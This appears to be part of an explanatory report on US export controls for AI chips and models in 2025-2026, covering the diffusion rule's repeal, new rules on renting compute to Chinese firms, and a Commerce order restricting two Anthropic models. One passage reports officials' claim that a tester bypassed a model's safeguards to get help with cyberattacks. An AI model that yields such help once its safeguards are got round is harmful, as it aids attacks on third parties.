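| Announce sites and invite bids | 31 March 2025 | 16 candidates listed in April 2025; offers invited for Paducah in November 2025 |
| Choose developers | 30 June 2025 | Portsmouth in March 2026; Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026 |
| Start construction | 1 January 2026 | Ceremony at Portsmouth in March 2026; county still awaiting construction in November |
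| Full operation | 31 December 2027 | Paducah expected in 2031, Portsmouth in 2032 |

Mowshowitz was right to doubt the dates, though most of the delay had causes other than NEPA. The Energy Department took until 2026 to choose developers, and the known obstacles at Portsmouth include state permits, cultural sites and the need for new power plants.

Biden's officials wrote the testing condition for projects like Portsmouth, where a leading AI company, OpenAI, plans to run its models. Under the old order, SB Energy would have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute covering OpenAI's models in any frontier data center on the federal part of the campus. The buildings on private land would have been exempt.

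## The chip rule under Trump: forecasts and outcomes

Mowshowitz expected Trump to keep most of the chip rule. So did Patel and colleagues, who thought the rule fitted an "America first" policy and was ultimately necessary. In *AI #99* Mowshowitz also predicted that countries outside the group of close allies would ask for better terms, and that Trump would gladly lift restrictions as part of a deal. Mowshowitz thought Washington would be more eager to bargain with Brazil or India than with Malaysia and Singapore, where the final customer was often ByteDance.

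There was some reason to expect continuity. Biden's officials had consulted Trump's team about the rule, according to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

In a *Wall Street Journal* article, "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called on Trump to tighten the rules on chip exports, warning that China would otherwise catch up. They also wanted faster data center construction, more use of AI in government and an assessment of how AI systems could threaten national security. Mowshowitz agreed with every proposal but had hoped Amodei would not "play into all this".

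### Trump drops the rule

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which ended AI developers' duty to report their training runs and test results. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Neither order repealed the chip rule, which was issued under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

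On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American partners and allies had also protested. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, warned clients not to assume that repeal would mean a general loosening, and rightly advised them to prepare for new controls of some kind.

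Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, at the start of a Gulf tour that produced plans for large AI data centers there and in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, an Emirati one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The chip rule's cap would have allowed a whole country only about 13,000 under ordinary licenses. Mowshowitz was right about the deals but wrong that Trump would keep the rule. The 2023 controls already required licenses for both countries, so Trump did not need the rule to bargain with them.

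On China, Trump moved away from what Amodei and Pottinger had recommended. BIS had refused licenses to send advanced chips there by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, January 2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. It limits shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

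The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, opposed selling China one of these chips, Nvidia's H200. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### Eighteen months without a repeal

The chip rule was still law after May 2025 because BIS had not published a rule repealing it. BIS described the repeal as "announced" on its web page and as "initiated" in the PDF of the same announcement.

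Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether BIS should have submitted the announcement to Congress. GAO replied on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but that the decision to stop enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because officials had given enforcement staff a definite instruction, without presenting it as a draft or asking for comments.

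The delay also put an older control on China in doubt. The problem arose in three steps, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) sets out:

1. From 17 November 2023, the headquarters test required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, even in countries such as Malaysia where other buyers needed none.
2. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, as it applied to the most powerful class of chips, into the section of the regulations that contained the chip rule's new worldwide requirement.
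3. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the chip rule. It did not say whether the older requirement, which was now part of the same section, still applied.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the result a loophole. FDD (2026) noted that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located, had surged over the past year. But data center construction was also booming there, and FDD said it was unclear how many chips Chinese firms had bought this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) cited a report that they had bought hundreds of thousands.

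BIS published its guidance on 31 May 2026. It held that the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries predated the chip rule and had never lapsed, so the promise not to enforce the rule covered only sales to other buyers. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the requirements had "been in place since 2023". BIS added that legitimate data center operators could, until further notice, keep using the chips they already had.

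BIS has a reasonable legal case, since the requirement was in the regulations throughout. But exporters had good reason to be confused, because the May 2025 announcement made no exception for Chinese subsidiaries and GAO had just described it as a "blanket" policy of non-enforcement.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, warned that Chinese subsidiaries might still be able to order advanced AI chips from the chipmaker TSMC under the guidance, according to Tom's Hardware. In a letter included in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, suggested that BIS formally repeal the chip rule and use the same document to tighten controls by restoring a separate worldwide license requirement for chip factories' exports.

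### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the chip rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that also added new controls. Gayed (2026) gives the new rule's citation in the title of *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release.

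Days earlier, Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal that included reports of $12 billion in chip deals with Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so the scandal may explain the rule's timing more than its content.

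BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept two parts of the chip rule, the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US law over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, the exception lets companies ship chips without a license for development, production or storage, as long as the recipient has no Chinese parent.

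Under the new rule, BIS again requires licenses for the countries covered before 2025 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers there don't need a license if they or their ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report the sale. Patel and colleagues correctly expected trouble for Malaysia and Singapore. The added countries include Brazil, for which Mowshowitz had expected a deal, but not India.

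The biggest addition addresses the rental gap. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It now limits the effect of that position by controlling the chips in the data center. A company needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

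Linked data centers that work as a single system count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. The control also applies when an operator transfers chips or starts using them for such customers after the original export. Operators whose data centers already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable.

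Oracle, for example, can bring chips into Malaysia under the exclusion because it is an American company. But if it wants to use them to rent ByteDance more than 760 H100s' worth of computing, its supplier needs a license. This requirement depends heavily on what the supplier knows about the final customer. The 2023 headquarters test had the same weakness, although BIS now expects thorough checks on who owns and controls customers.

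| | Chip rule of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where buyers need licenses | Every country, with exceptions | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| Limits on quantity | Country caps of about 50,000 H100s over three years | No country caps |
| American companies abroad | Limits on the share of their computing in each country | No license needed in the five added countries, but exporters must report sales |
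| Renting to Chinese companies | Cloud companies watch for very large training runs | License if a data center provides more than about 760 H100s' worth |
| Model weights | License for the most advanced closed models | No control |

In 2026 BIS stopped trying to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and focused on Chinese users. An Indian company can now build a cluster of any size without a license if it doesn't serve customers from China or other embargoed countries. The new rule offers less protection than the old one against the theft of a powerful model from a data center abroad, but it goes much further in stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy.

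### Model weights and the order to Anthropic

BIS never enforced the control on model weights. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used other parts of export law against two AI models.

On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

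The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license if a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

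The department therefore did not rely on the 2025 control on weights. That control would not have helped much anyway, because it did not restrict online use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also calls it unlikely that the department used the 2025 classification, on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the chip rule in May 2025. But the classification was still in the regulations in June 2026, though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

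Both grounds were open to challenge. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. BIS had also said for years that using software remotely was not an export. The Harvard essay pointed out that someone who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could respond that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay countered that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though a programmer can reconstruct the source code from it.

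Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested the narrower argument that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he thought this would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and their adequacy was the point in dispute.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the notice and consultation process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models had the same abilities. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees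 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 from 26 June. On 30 June it dropped the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block models that outside testers found too dangerous, but with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The 2025 control at least had a published threshold that applied to every company, whereas Anthropic received a private letter about two of its products.

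### China's computing gap

Amodei and Pottinger had warned that China would catch up without tighter controls. In November 2026, China was still far behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's power capacity from its cooling equipment, and from that how many Huawei chips it probably held. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

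Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now. The gap in chip production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, with roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one of the main limits on Huawei. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028, but also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

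Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls. The controls responsible are those that began in 2022, since BIS never enforced the chip rule's main requirements. Huawei's lag also supports Egan's argument that countries subject to the caps would have struggled to find another supplier.

Chinese companies can make up some of the difference by renting foreign computing. They will have remote access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. The 2026 figure is nearly equal to the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The forecast for 2027 dates from October, before BIS issued its rule on rented computing.
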